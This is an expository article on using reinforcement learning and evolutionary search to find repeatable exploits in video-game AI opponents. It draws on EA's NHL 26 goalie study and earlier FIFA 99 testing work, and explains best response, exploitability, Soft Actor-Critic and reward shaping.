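# Using reinforcement learning to find exploits in video-game AI opponents

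## Game opponents, exploits and learning by trial and error

In many video games the computer controls the player's opponents, such as the goalie in a hockey game, the guards in a shooter or the rival commander in a strategy game. Players probe these opponents for weaknesses and eventually find a move that works almost every time. Studios employ human testers to find such moves before players do. Reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, can do part of that search. The studio trains a program, called the attacking agent, to beat the game's opponent using only the inputs a human player has, and testers then look at how it wins. Electronic Arts (EA) tried this on the goalie in a development version of its ice hockey game *EA SPORTS NHL 26*, and *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) reports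 the results.

### What controls a game opponent

In *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed seventeen people who build game characters at large studios, small studios and research labs. Those at studios mostly relied on four techniques, in all of which people write the logic. A finite state machine keeps a character in one of a few modes, such as patrolling, chasing or fleeing, with a rule for each switch between them. A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in branches, which the game runs through repeatedly to pick the next action. A utility system scores every available action with a formula and picks the one with the highest score. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a given goal.

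Trained neural networks were rare in released games at the time. Jacob and colleagues cited creatures in *Source of Madness*, and research bots that played *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II* from outside the games. Computing time was one obstacle. An engineer on a sports game had three milliseconds to work out the actions of twenty-four opponents on seven-year-old hardware, and an engineer on a shooter chose a utility system over a neural network for a similar reason. Seventeen interviews are a small sample, and the use of neural networks in games may have changed in the six years since.

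The difference matters little for the search described here, because the attacking agent only needs to play against the opponent, however that opponent was built. Fuchs and colleagues do not describe how EA built the NHL goalie, and their method does not depend on it.

Studios also don't want the strongest opponent they can build. *Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs* (Butt, Sherin and colleagues, 2023) counts an unbeatable opponent as a fault. Its example is *The Political Machine*, an election game in which the computer's George Washington won every state and players could get no further. One designer told Jacob and colleagues that an enemy's role is to die in a way that keeps the player immersed in the game. To do that, an enemy must have moves the player can anticipate, a quality designers call readability. Two engineers found it harder to build a good opponent for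 a novice than for an expert.

The regular behavior that makes an opponent readable also makes it vulnerable to a repeated trick. Reusing a character somewhere its designers never planned for can also create a weakness. One studio put a large boss monster on a map made for small creatures, where it stood still because it couldn't reach the player. The developers had to add special instructions that made the monster back away and lure the player out of hiding.

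### What counts as an exploit

From here on, "exploit" means a repeatable strategy that succeeds far more often than the game's designers intend. *Software Testing by Active Learning for Commercial Games*, an earlier study of EA's FIFA football series, uses the term "sweet spots" for situations where scoring is too easy.

Games go wrong in several other ways, which Butt and colleagues sorted into 63 categories after reviewing 189 academic and industry sources. *Cuphead* could crash after a player performed a parry, fired a shot and then died, a software failure that any program can detect by checking whether the game has stopped. A missing or corrupted image is a presentation fault and doesn't affect the odds of winning. Another category, "artificial stupidity", covers characters whose behaviour ruins the impression of intelligence, such as the dinosaurs in *Trespasser* that stood twitching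 as they switched between activities. An exploit can involve that kind of failure, but an opponent can also look sensible while repeatedly conceding goals.

The taxonomy's closest match to an exploit is a balance fault of the "too easy" type. One example is a bug in *League of Legends* that let players kill any enemy, including bosses, with a single attack. A programming error caused that bug, but an exploit can also arise when each line of code works as intended and the combination gives players an unplanned advantage.

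It is harder to tell an exploit from a legitimate strong strategy, because both win often and the difference depends on what the designers intended. Suppose a shot from close range scores 60% of the time. The game is working if the designers wanted to reward players for getting that close, but testers have found something to fix if the designers expected the goalie to stop most such shots. Intentions can also change, as when players of the *Tribes* games discovered that they could ski down slopes at great speed and the developers decided to keep it. Human testers face the same difficulty, and a designer told Jacob and colleagues that testers may mistake unusual but desirable behaviour for a bug.

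### One hockey attempt as a learning problem

A single attempt from the NHL study illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. A forward starts near the centre line with only the goalie to beat. At each decision the agent receives an *observation*: the position, velocity and orientation of the puck, the net and the goalie relative to the forward, along with the agent's last eight actions. It responds with an *action*, here a setting of the controller's two sticks and at most one button. The game advances a few frames and returns a *reward*, a number that is high when the forward scores. The whole attempt is an *episode*. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, in this case a neural network.

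Training starts from a network with random settings, so the forward plays without a plan at first, but it occasionally scores. The learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to reward more likely in similar situations, repeating this over many attempts. Nobody has to tell the agent what a feint is for or where the goalie is weak.

In symbols, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

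$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a goal earns 1, everything else earns 0 and $\gamma$ is 1, then $J(\pi)$ is simply the goal rate, the share of attempts that end in a goal. Fuchs and colleagues add shaping rewards, small payments for progress such as moving the puck closer to the net, because an agent that is paid only for goals may wait a long time for its first one. With those payments the return and the goal rate are no longer the same number, and a tester should look at the goal rate.

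People who train game characters with reinforcement learning often complain that it optimizes the reward exactly as specified, even when the result isn't what they intended. A designer interviewed by Jacob and colleagues had learned to distrust unusually high returns, which came from agents that had found a way to collect reward without doing the task. This tendency is useful for finding exploits, provided that the reward stays tied to beating the opponent.

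### A fixed opponent is part of the environment

Learning in a two-sided game like hockey is difficult when both sides learn, because each side's improvement changes the problem the other faces. A studio testing a finished opponent avoids this. The opponent's rule doesn't change during training, so the agent can treat the goalie, like the ice and the boards, as part of the environment that responds to its actions.

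Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, write this step out. Let $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ be the probability that the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the attacker takes action $a$ and the opponent takes action $b$. If the opponent follows a fixed policy $\omega$, which picks $b$ with probability $\omega(b \mid s)$, one can average over its choices:

$$T_\omega(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \omega(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

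The left-hand side no longer includes the opponent's action, so the problem is now a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's own action. Standard algorithms apply to it. The attacker cannot see inside the opponent, so it does not know $T_\omega$ in advance and has to learn by playing.

Training against a frozen opponent can save a good deal of effort. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, and then trained separate agents to beat a frozen copy of it. A network with three layers of 64 units was enough for the attackers, and one with layers four times as wide earned no more.

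An opponent is "fixed" if its rule for choosing moves stays the same, even if the moves themselves vary. A goalie that reacts to every feint is fixed, and so is one that picks between two saves at random with constant odds. A goalie that remembers earlier shots is also fixed, as long as the state $s$ includes that memory. The argument no longer holds if the opponent keeps learning during training or developers patch it halfway through, because $T_\omega$ then changes.

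### Best response and exploitability

The ideal result of the search has a name in game theory. Write $u(\alpha, \omega)$ for the average reward of an attacker with policy $\alpha$ against an opponent with policy $\omega$. A *best response* to $\omega$ is a policy that makes this as large as possible:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\omega) \in \arg\max_{\alpha} u(\alpha, \omega).$$

To judge how bad a weakness is, game theorists compare that maximum with what the attacker would earn if both sides played perfectly. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, this amount is the *value* of the game,

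$$v = \max_{\alpha} \min_{\omega} u(\alpha, \omega) = \min_{\omega} \max_{\alpha} u(\alpha, \omega),$$

and the *exploitability* of the opponent is the difference:

$$E(\omega) = \max_{\alpha} u(\alpha, \omega) - v.$$

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) define exploitability for a pair of policies, one for each player, as the average of the two policies' shortfalls. For testing a single opponent, that opponent's shortfall is enough.

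Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of all this. In this example, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%.

| Attacker always plays | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

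Always playing paper earns an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Mixing in other moves lowers the average, so paper is the best response. The value of the game is 0, because either player can break even on average against anybody by choosing each move with equal probability. The opponent's exploitability is therefore 0.25.

Always playing paper is a poor general strategy, since anyone who notices will switch to scissors and win every round. A best response is fitted to one opponent and may lose to everybody else. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case in Go, where attacking agents beat the superhuman program KataGo but lost to amateurs.

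### Why a trained attacker gives only a lower bound

Exploitability involves a maximum over every possible policy, and training produces one policy, $\hat{\alpha}$. Whatever it earns, the best response earns at least as much:

$$u(\hat{\alpha}, \omega) - v \;\le\; E(\omega).$$

In the rock-paper-scissors case, a learner that settled on rock would score 0, and the opponent would appear to have no weakness. A learner that played paper 60% of the time and rock 40% would score 0.15. Both figures correctly measure how well the learner did, but they underestimate how much a better strategy could exploit the opponent.

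How far an attacker falls short of the maximum possible winnings can be measured only where that maximum is known. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) computes it exactly for small versions of poker and reports each agent's winnings as a fraction of it. Timbers and colleagues tested two attackers in a simplified two-player Texas hold'em against opponents whose exploitability they could calculate. Against an opponent that always calls, their trained attacker recovered 69% of the true exploitability, while an older search method built on poker rules of thumb recovered 99%. Against an opponent that acts at random, the trained attacker recovered 98.9% and the older method 64.6%. An attacker that does well against one opponent can therefore miss about a third of another's exploitability, so a low result may reflect the attacker as much as the opponent.

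Dewey and colleagues therefore call their result a lower bound. In the three-player game, their attackers averaged about 1 unit a round against a barely trained Solly and about 0.25 against later versions. This is decent evidence that Solly became harder to beat, but a line of play that none of the attackers tried might earn more.

For a tester the inequality has a lopsided consequence. An agent that scores on 80% of its attempts has demonstrated a weakness, and one that fails to score has demonstrated very little. (The bound applies to the agent's true average. A strategy that really works half the time can score 58 goals in 100 attempts by luck, so the measurement needs enough fresh attempts.)

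### Intended success instead of perfect play

The value $v$ is a poor yardstick for a commercial game because nobody knows it. Timbers and colleagues put no-limit Texas hold'em at about $10^{160}$ decision points, far too many for an exact calculation, and a hockey game with continuous movement is no easier. One side always attacks the goalie, so the game also lacks the symmetry that makes the value 0 in rock-paper-scissors.

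Even a known value would answer the wrong question. Suppose a perfect goalie would concede 5% of attempts, the designers want a good player to score on 30%, and the best response to the actual goalie scores on exactly 30%. Its exploitability is 25 percentage points, and the designers have nothing to fix. The figure a studio cares about is the excess over its own intention,

$$\text{excess} = G(\hat{\alpha}, \omega) - g,$$

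where $G$ is the goal rate the agent achieves and $g$ the rate the designers want for that kind of chance. If an agent scores on 80% where the designers wanted 30%, the excess is 50 points, and it doesn't matter what a perfect goalie would have done. The lower-bound argument still holds, since a better attacker might find a larger excess.

Timbers and colleagues note another limit of exploitability as a measure. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play gets the same score as a program that always resigns, because a perfect attacker beats both every time. They suggest also looking at how much training the attacker needs. This matters to studios too, because a trick that players find in the first week does more damage than one that takes months to find. However, a network's training time is only a rough guide to how soon people will find a trick.

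In practice, a tester can rarely look up $g$. Fuchs and colleagues give no intended goal rate for any kind of shot, and they argue that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them. In their study, a human expert reviews the strategies the agents found and decides which the designers would not want.

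## Early exploit searches in FIFA 99

In 2004 and 2005, two Canadian university groups worked with EA to search for easy goals in the football game *FIFA 99*. A University of Calgary group looked for sequences of button presses that score repeatedly, and a University of Alberta group mapped the situations in which players score too often. Both groups chose some inputs, played them, counted the goals and used the results to choose better inputs. Neither trained an agent that watches the game and reacts to it.

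### Evolving a sequence of button presses

In *Evolutionary behavior testing of commercial computer games*, Chan, Denzinger and colleagues at Calgary treated an attack as a list of inputs. Each input is one of twelve: move in one of eight directions, pass, shoot, switch control to another footballer, or do nothing. There are $12^{20}$ possible lists of only 20 inputs, about $4 \times 10^{21}$, which is too many to try. The group therefore used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate lists, scores each one, and makes new lists by combining and altering the better ones.

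Every candidate starts from the kickoff against a computer-controlled team. It succeeds if it scores before the ball goes out or the other team gets it. The score for a single run, where lower is better, is

$$f = \begin{cases} j & \text{if the goal comes at step } j, \\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i & \text{if there is no goal,} \end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the length of the list and $d_i$ measures how far the attack is from scoring at step $i$. While the attackers have the ball, $d_i$ is the distance from the ball carrier to the opponent's goal, multiplied by a penalty for the part of the field he is in. Once they have lost it, $d_i$ is a fixed number larger than any of those products.

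A goal at step 40 therefore gives a run a total of 40, while a failed attack adds a distance at every step and usually ends with a far higher total. A sequence's fitness is the sum of its totals over ten runs, so a sequence that fails even once normally ranks below one that scores every time. Among sequences that always score, shorter ones rank higher, and they are easier for a tester to analyse. The distances work like a shaping reward because they let the algorithm distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones.

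The penalties vary across four zones: the penalty box, the rest of the final third of the field, the rest of the opponent's half, and everything behind the halfway line. Equal penalties would push the search towards the goal as fast as possible, so Chan and colleagues set slightly higher penalties near the goal to encourage attacks that hold the ball back for a while and catch the defenders off guard. All the scoring sequences they found play around midfield before a deep pass. That pattern may result as much from the penalties as from the defenders, and a search with other penalties might have found different weaknesses.

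The search created new candidates through crossover and mutation. Crossover cut two lists of inputs at the same point and joined the start of one to the end of the other. Mutation replaced one input with a random one. Both usually changed a part of the attack that was working, so Chan and colleagues added targeted versions. The program recorded the earliest step at which a candidate lost the ball in any of its runs, and the targeted versions changed the list just before that step. They were used four times as often as the standard versions. Early experiments without the targeted versions were not very successful, but the group did not measure the difference in a controlled comparison.

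### The goals it found

Three sequences from the same series of tests show the algorithm improving on its earlier results. All three start the same way, leaving an attacker with one defender and the goalie to beat. In the earliest, the attacker dribbles right up to the goalie, who fouls him, and the ball rolls into the net anyway. A descendant of that sequence adds a feint that prevents the foul, and the attacker dribbles the ball into the net, which is a little risky with a defender close by. In a further descendant, he feints and then kicks the ball into the empty net, leaving the defender no chance to stop it.

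Another sequence depends on a defender's mistake. A winger kicks the ball hard towards the goal line near the corner, and he and a defender race after it. The ball looks as if it will go out, and the defender slows down. The winger catches up, crosses the ball just before it reaches the line, and an unmarked teammate scores. This would be realistic and rather funny if it happened once in a match, but the defender makes the same mistake every time the player repeats the move.

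The plays are long, which gives the opponents many chances to break them up, but they seldom do. Chan and colleagues suggested raising the odds of an interception, which would weaken many of these plays at once. They also noted that human players would find the timing hard to reproduce.

### Adding the corner kick

Besides pressing a button, a player taking a corner kick sets two coordinates for the target and an angle for the height of the kick. *Dealing with parameterized actions in behavior testing of commercial computer games* (Denzinger, Loose and colleagues, 2005) extended the Calgary method to handle these settings by evolving two populations side by side, one of 20 kicks and one of 10 button sequences.

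Each button sequence runs once with each kick, for 200 attempts per generation. A sequence scores well if it works with many kicks. A kick's fitness depends on how well the sequences do with it and on the situation immediately after the kick, which the group weighted 20 to 1 over the sequences' results. A kick that goes straight to the opponents therefore scores badly regardless of the button sequence that follows.

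The shortest scoring combination is a kick, one press to the left and a shot. The step to the left gives the attacker some room as the goalie comes out, and the attacker shoots past him. The search found this combination in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and it scored every time in the experiments.

The group also counted a penalty shot as a success, and they were surprised that the search found more ways to win penalties than to score goals. In one, the sequence switches control away from the attacker with the ball, and the game steers him almost out of the penalty box. Control switches back just as a defender brings him down from behind, barely inside the box. Human players don't normally give up control of the attacker who has the ball, so testers are unlikely to have tried this much.

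### How luck gets onto the list

*FIFA 99* includes random effects, so the same inputs can score in one run but not in the next. Chan and colleagues at first flagged every sequence that scored in all ten of its runs. When they replayed the flagged sequences at normal speed, some didn't score.

Luck is enough to explain this. If a sequence has a true goal rate $p$ and the runs are independent, it scores ten times out of ten with probability $p^{10}$. For a rate of 70%,

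$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028,$$

or about 2.8%. That is small for one sequence, but a genetic algorithm tries a great many. Suppose a search produces 1,000 sequences that score 70% of the time and 10 that score 95% of the time. On average, 28 of the 70% sequences pass the test and 6 of the 95% sequences do. More than four-fifths of the flagged list then consists of 70% sequences that had a lucky streak. The same luck also affects the search itself, because a candidate with a flattering score is more likely to become a parent.

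To fix this, the group ran each flagged sequence another 100 times and kept only those that scored at least 80 goals. About 100 sequences passed. The table gives the chance of passing each test for several true goal rates, again assuming independent runs.

| True goal rate | Scores 10 out of 10 | Scores at least 80 out of 100 | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.01% |
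| 70% | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 56% | 6% |
| 90% | 35% | 99.9% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% | over 99.9% | 60% |

In the example above, the reruns would remove nearly all of the 28 lucky sequences and none of the 6 good ones. However, the table shows that the ten-out-of-ten rule also rejects about two-thirds of the sequences that score 90% of the time, and a designer would certainly want to know about those.

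The 2.8% figure is optimistic because the runs were not fully independent. Chan and colleagues noticed that the game's random number generator was "not so random" when the program called it many times in quick succession. If all ten runs used the same random numbers, a 70% sequence would pass 70% of the time. They therefore spread out the 100 reruns instead of doing them back to back.

Denzinger and colleagues flagged a combination after a single success and relied on the 100 reruns alone to filter out weak ones. A combination that works 70% of the time then reaches the final list about 1.2% of the time, roughly 25 times as often as under the previous year's two tests. The looser rule also discards far fewer of the very good combinations.

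How much this error matters depends on what the designers intended. An attack that scores from 70% of kickoffs is far too effective for football, even if the tester believed it always scored, so the lucky streaks here mostly exaggerated real weaknesses. But if designers want a close-range shot to succeed 60% of the time, the same error could lead a developer to fix something that already works.

### Mapping where goals are easy

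The Alberta group wanted a picture of a whole range of situations instead of a list of winning moves. Southey, Xiao and colleagues (2005), in *Semi-Automated Gameplay Analysis by Machine Learning*, describe their tool, SAGA-ML, mainly through two cases. In the corner kick, the player picks the point where the ball will land and computer-controlled teammates try to score from it. That choice takes two numbers, so the space to search is a flat map. In the shooter-goalie case, a lone shooter faces the goalie. The position of the shooter, the position of the goalie and the point the shooter aims at take two numbers each, which makes six dimensions. (The version in *Software Testing by Active Learning for Commercial Games* has four, because there the game aims the shot.)

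SAGA-ML works in a loop:

1. It picks situations at random, plays each one in the game and records the result.
2. A standard rule-learning program summarises the results as if-then rules, for example that a shooter within 5 metres of the goalie and at a certain angle scores more than 70% of the time.
3. It takes new samples on both sides of the boundaries that the rules draw between easy and hard situations.
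4. It learns the rules again from all the samples, and repeats the process until the rules stop changing or time runs out.

Each rule about coordinates covers a rectangle on the corner-kick map. If several rectangles overlap and their rules make the same prediction, the tool merges them into one region and samples only along its outer edge. Another kick into the middle of a region where players clearly score adds little information, but one near the edge helps show how far the region extends. In the experiments, half of the new samples went to the edges and half to areas that no rule covered yet. Without the second half, the loop could easily overlook a good scoring spot that the initial sample had missed.

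The choice of measurements also affects the rules. The game stores positions as field coordinates, but the result of a shot depends on distances and angles. A learner given only coordinates may need many rectangles to express one simple rule. The group therefore first converted the positions to distances and angles, using knowledge of the code that the game's developers would already have.

The corner-kick map contained a large region around one goalpost where, if a single teammate touched the ball after the kick, the chance of a goal was more than 40%. When the group watched kicks into this region, they saw a nearby defender run away from the ball instead of intercepting it. The group deliberately ignored tiny spots that only a computer could aim at, but this region was big enough for a player to hit repeatedly.

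The group checked the maps against exhaustive sampling on a fine grid. For the corner kick, *Software Testing by Active Learning for Commercial Games* reports that purely random sampling found the high-scoring areas about as well as most of the smarter methods, although it generally wrongly marked more areas as easy. In the shooter-goalie case, several of the smarter methods found more of the easy areas than random sampling did. On artificial problems with four to ten dimensions, random sampling fell further behind as the number of dimensions grew, because the space to search grows so quickly. If each dimension is divided into ten parts, a two-dimensional map has 100 cells and a six-dimensional one has a million.

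Southey, Holte and colleagues report in *Machine Learning for Semi-Automated Gameplay Analysis* that EA gave them the source code of a *FIFA 99* test version, and that their tool, SAGA-ML, needed only minor changes to run with *FIFA 2004*. EA's Vancouver studio then used SAGA-ML and its map viewer in-house while developing the series. The group also proposed rerunning a fixed set of samples after each change to the game. The studio's decision to adopt the tool is decent evidence that its developers found the maps useful. Figures for the weaknesses they fixed or the testing time they saved would strengthen that evidence, but the group doesn't give any.

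### What fixed inputs cannot find

Both groups fixed the player's inputs before each attempt began. The Calgary sequences use the same button presses whether the goalie stays on his line or rushes out, and an Alberta corner kick is a single decision. Teammates controlled by the game still react during the attempt.

This limits how much of a weakness the search can reveal. Suppose a goalie dives left or right with equal odds, early enough for a shooter to see it and aim the other way. A player who watches the dive scores every time. A fixed shot scores half the time, and if an attack contains two such moments, a fixed sequence gets through both only a quarter of the time. The Calgary filter would throw it out, although the goalie is hopeless against anyone who looks. In the notation of the previous section, a fixed sequence is a policy that ignores its observations, so

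$$\max_{\text{fixed sequences}} u(\alpha, \omega) \;\le\; \max_{\text{all policies}} u(\alpha, \omega).$$

A developer can easily replay and study a fixed sequence that scores 80 times out of 100 despite the game's randomness. But searching for fixed sequences favours mistakes that opponents make at predictable moments, like the defender who slows down near the goal line. The NHL agent observes the puck and the goalie at every decision, so it can also learn to exploit mistakes that vary between attempts.

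Southey and colleagues identified moving from fixed sequences to policies as a key direction for future work. Later studies at Calgary partly made this change. In *Improving Testing of Multi-Unit Computer Players for Unwanted Behavior using Coordination Macros*, Atalla and Denzinger (2009) kept the evolved sequences but added macros, instructions that each unit interprets according to the current situation. In a real-time strategy game, testing with macros exposed weaknesses that the older method had missed within the same resource limit.

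*Behavior Learning-Based Testing of Starcraft Competition Entries* (Blackadar and Denzinger, 2011) compared three versions of the method on programs from a 2010 *StarCraft* competition. Excluding programs that crashed, it tested ten pairings of a program with a battle scenario. Sequences without macros won none. Adding macros for single units, such as "move within range of the weakest enemy and attack it", won one. Adding macros that coordinate several units won all ten. FreScBot had won both of the tournaments that the scenarios came from, but in one battle it split its army into three groups and never reunited them, and the evolved attackers beat the groups one at a time.

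This supports using inputs that depend on the situation, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of reacting. The single-unit macros also respond to the state of the battle, and they barely helped. Most of the gain came with coordination, and people had written those macros from their knowledge of *StarCraft*.

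## Training one agent to beat a fixed opponent

The NHL 26 agent can react to the goalie, unlike the fixed button sequences from FIFA 99. Fuchs and colleagues started with the simplest version of the search, training one agent to score against one goalie with no incentive to look for a second exploit.

### The hockey setup

The forward starts each attempt at a slightly different spot near the centre line, which helps the agent explore and discourages strategies that only work from one exact starting point.

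The agent receives numbers describing the puck, the net and the goalie, along with its own last eight actions, instead of the screen image. It acts every five frames, so these actions cover the last 40 frames. They probably help because a movement takes time to play out, and the current state of the game doesn't show which movement the forward has already started.

The agent skates with one controller stick and moves the hockey stick with the other. It also has five buttons, some of which perform dekes (feints that draw the goalie out of position). Fuchs and colleagues limited these controls further so that humans could carry out the agent's strategies.

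The agent earns a reward for scoring goals and two shaping rewards, one for moving the puck closer to the net and one for each shot. The shot reward is based on the game's own estimate of the shot's chance of going in.

### Why a slow game needs an efficient algorithm

A full-scale game produces training data slowly. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give figures for another EA game, *EA SPORTS FC 25*, in which they trained a football goalkeeper. With non-essential graphics turned off, the game ran at up to 120 frames a second, and one computer could run five copies at once. The agent chose an action every five frames, so the computer collected about

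$$5 \times \frac{120}{5} = 120$$

samples a second. Environments built for research can produce thousands.

Many learning algorithms, including the widely used PPO, are *on-policy*, which means they need new samples from the current policy for nearly every update. An *off-policy* algorithm reuses old samples, which is a big advantage when the speed of the game limits training. Fuchs and colleagues chose Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). A follow-up by the same group, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), tested SAC on a real four-legged robot, which can't be run faster than real time. The robot learned to walk in about 160,000 time steps, or two hours.

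SAC can still be slow in a commercial game. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025), Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues found that standard SAC needed four days to match the goalkeeper already in FC 25. They later cut a training session to about 12 hours, partly by having the agent learn more from stored data and practise selected situations instead of whole matches. The hockey attackers took between 16 minutes and two and a half hours. The two tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but the goalkeeper probably took longer partly because it has to handle many kinds of attack, while an attacker needs only one that works.

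### How Soft Actor-Critic learns

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return. SAC adds a bonus for randomness:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the *entropy* of the policy, which is high when the agent spreads its choices over many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight given to randomness relative to reward.

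Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent plays. At each decision it draws an action $a$ from its policy, and the program stores the state $s$, the action, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ in a pool of past experience.
2. The program draws a random batch of stored samples from the pool.
3. It uses the batch to train two networks called Q-functions. Each one estimates $Q(s, a)$, the future reward and randomness bonuses the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy.
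4. It adjusts the policy to favour actions with high Q-values, while keeping some randomness.
5. It adjusts the temperature to keep the average entropy near a chosen target.

In the third step, the program moves each Q-function's estimate towards

$$y = r + \gamma \Big( \min_{i=1,2} \bar{Q}_i(s', a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s') \Big),$$

where $\bar{Q}_1$ and $\bar{Q}_2$ are slowly updated copies of the two networks. Taking the lower estimate matters because the policy seeks out high values, including values that are high by mistake. The formula also explains why old samples remain useful. The program draws the next action $a'$ from the current policy, so it doesn't matter which earlier policy produced the stored action $a$.

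The fourth step pushes the policy towards choosing each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. For example, suppose the agent can choose between two shots, with Q-values of 0.9 and 0.6.

| Temperature $\alpha$ | Chance of choosing the 0.9 shot | Chance of choosing the 0.6 shot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% |

At a high temperature the agent keeps trying the shot that looks weaker, which might turn out to be better, while at a low temperature it mostly repeats what already works. Because the fifth step controls only the average entropy, the agent can choose almost the same move every time in front of the net and still vary its moves where the choice matters less.

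### Handling buttons and sticks together

The original SAC only handles continuous actions, such as the angle of a stick, but a game controller also has buttons, which are either pressed or not. One solution is to allow only a few stick positions and list every combination of sticks and buttons. The hockey agent's two sticks have four axes. With five positions per axis, there are $5^4 = 625$ stick settings, and pairing each with one of five buttons or no button gives 3,750 actions.

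*Discrete and Continuous Action Representation for Practical RL in Video Games* (Delalleau, Peter and colleagues, 2019) describes a version developed at Ubisoft that avoids such a list, and the NHL study uses this design. The policy network outputs a probability for each button choice, along with an average and a spread for each stick axis. The program draws a button and stick positions from these distributions. The Q-function takes the state and the stick positions as input and returns a separate value for every button choice.

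Delalleau and colleagues gave the buttons and sticks separate temperatures. With a single temperature, the entropy of one could outweigh that of the other, and the agent might explore stick movements thoroughly while hardly trying the buttons. They used the method to train an agent to drive a car in a Ubisoft game, with continuous controls for steering and acceleration and a button for the handbrake.

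They also found a possible flaw when they tested the method on a simple football game with a goalkeeper, where it scored on about 73% of attempts, against 79% for a rival algorithm. Each type of action in that game has its own continuous settings, and the bonus for varying those settings shrinks when the agent rarely picks the action, so the agent may stop varying them. In hockey, the agent could explore a rarely used deke poorly for a similar reason, if the network sets the sticks separately for each button.

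### Exploits that need precision

The randomness bonus can also hinder the search. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a small problem in which SAC learns to make the wrong choice. The agent first picks between a good state and a bad one. In the good state it chooses a number between −1 and 1, earning 1 if the number lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and losing 20 otherwise. In the bad state it loses 1 whatever it does.

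The good state is clearly better for an agent that can aim. But with $\alpha = 1$, SAC also counts the entropy. Spreading choices evenly over an interval of length $L$ has entropy $\log L$, so the two states are worth about

$$\text{good: } 1 + \log 0.2 \approx -0.6, \qquad \text{bad: } -1 + \log 2 \approx -0.3.$$

SAC therefore learns to choose the bad state, where random actions carry no penalty. More training doesn't help, because this choice is optimal under SAC's objective. PPO learned the right choice. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated drone, where SAC always failed under realistic physics and PPO succeeded.

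In the same way, SAC could settle on a more forgiving strategy with a lower goal rate over an exploit that depends on an exact stick angle at an exact moment. In the NHL study, the size of this risk depends on the temperature, which SAC can reduce during training, and on the scale of the rewards. The risk is less serious for game testing than for flying a drone, because a trick that tolerates no error is hard for players too. However, dedicated players practise difficult tricks, and a studio shouldn't assume that SAC would find them.

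### Network size, hardware and stopping rule

The policy and the two Q-functions each have five hidden layers of 512 units, or a little over a million weights per network. The FC 25 goalkeeper has about 300,000 weights, because it runs inside the finished game and has only 200 microseconds for each decision. The hockey attacker can be larger because it only has to run on the tester's computer.

Fuchs and colleagues trained on a single PC with an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 graphics card and a Threadripper PRO 7975WX processor, and minimized rendering. They don't report how many samples the hockey game produced. If it produced 120 samples a second, as the football game did, the longest run in their first experiment would have produced about 1.1 million.

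Training stops when the agent's goal rate reaches 90% or hasn't improved for 50,000 training steps. This rule saves time and suits a tester who only needs to know that a weakness exists. However, the study doesn't look for the true best response, since training stops once one strategy reaches 90%, even if another would score every time.

The rule is based on goals, not total reward, so an agent can't pass by collecting shaping rewards without scoring. The shaping rewards can still affect which strategy the agent learns.

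### How shaping rewards steer the search

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when an extra reward is safe. Let $\Phi(s)$ be a score for how promising a state is, such as how close the puck is to the net. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ must have the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Adding these rewards over an episode cancels everything in between:

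$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero when the episode ends, the extra reward totals $-\Phi(s_0)$. This total depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy and doesn't change which one is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the problem, no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

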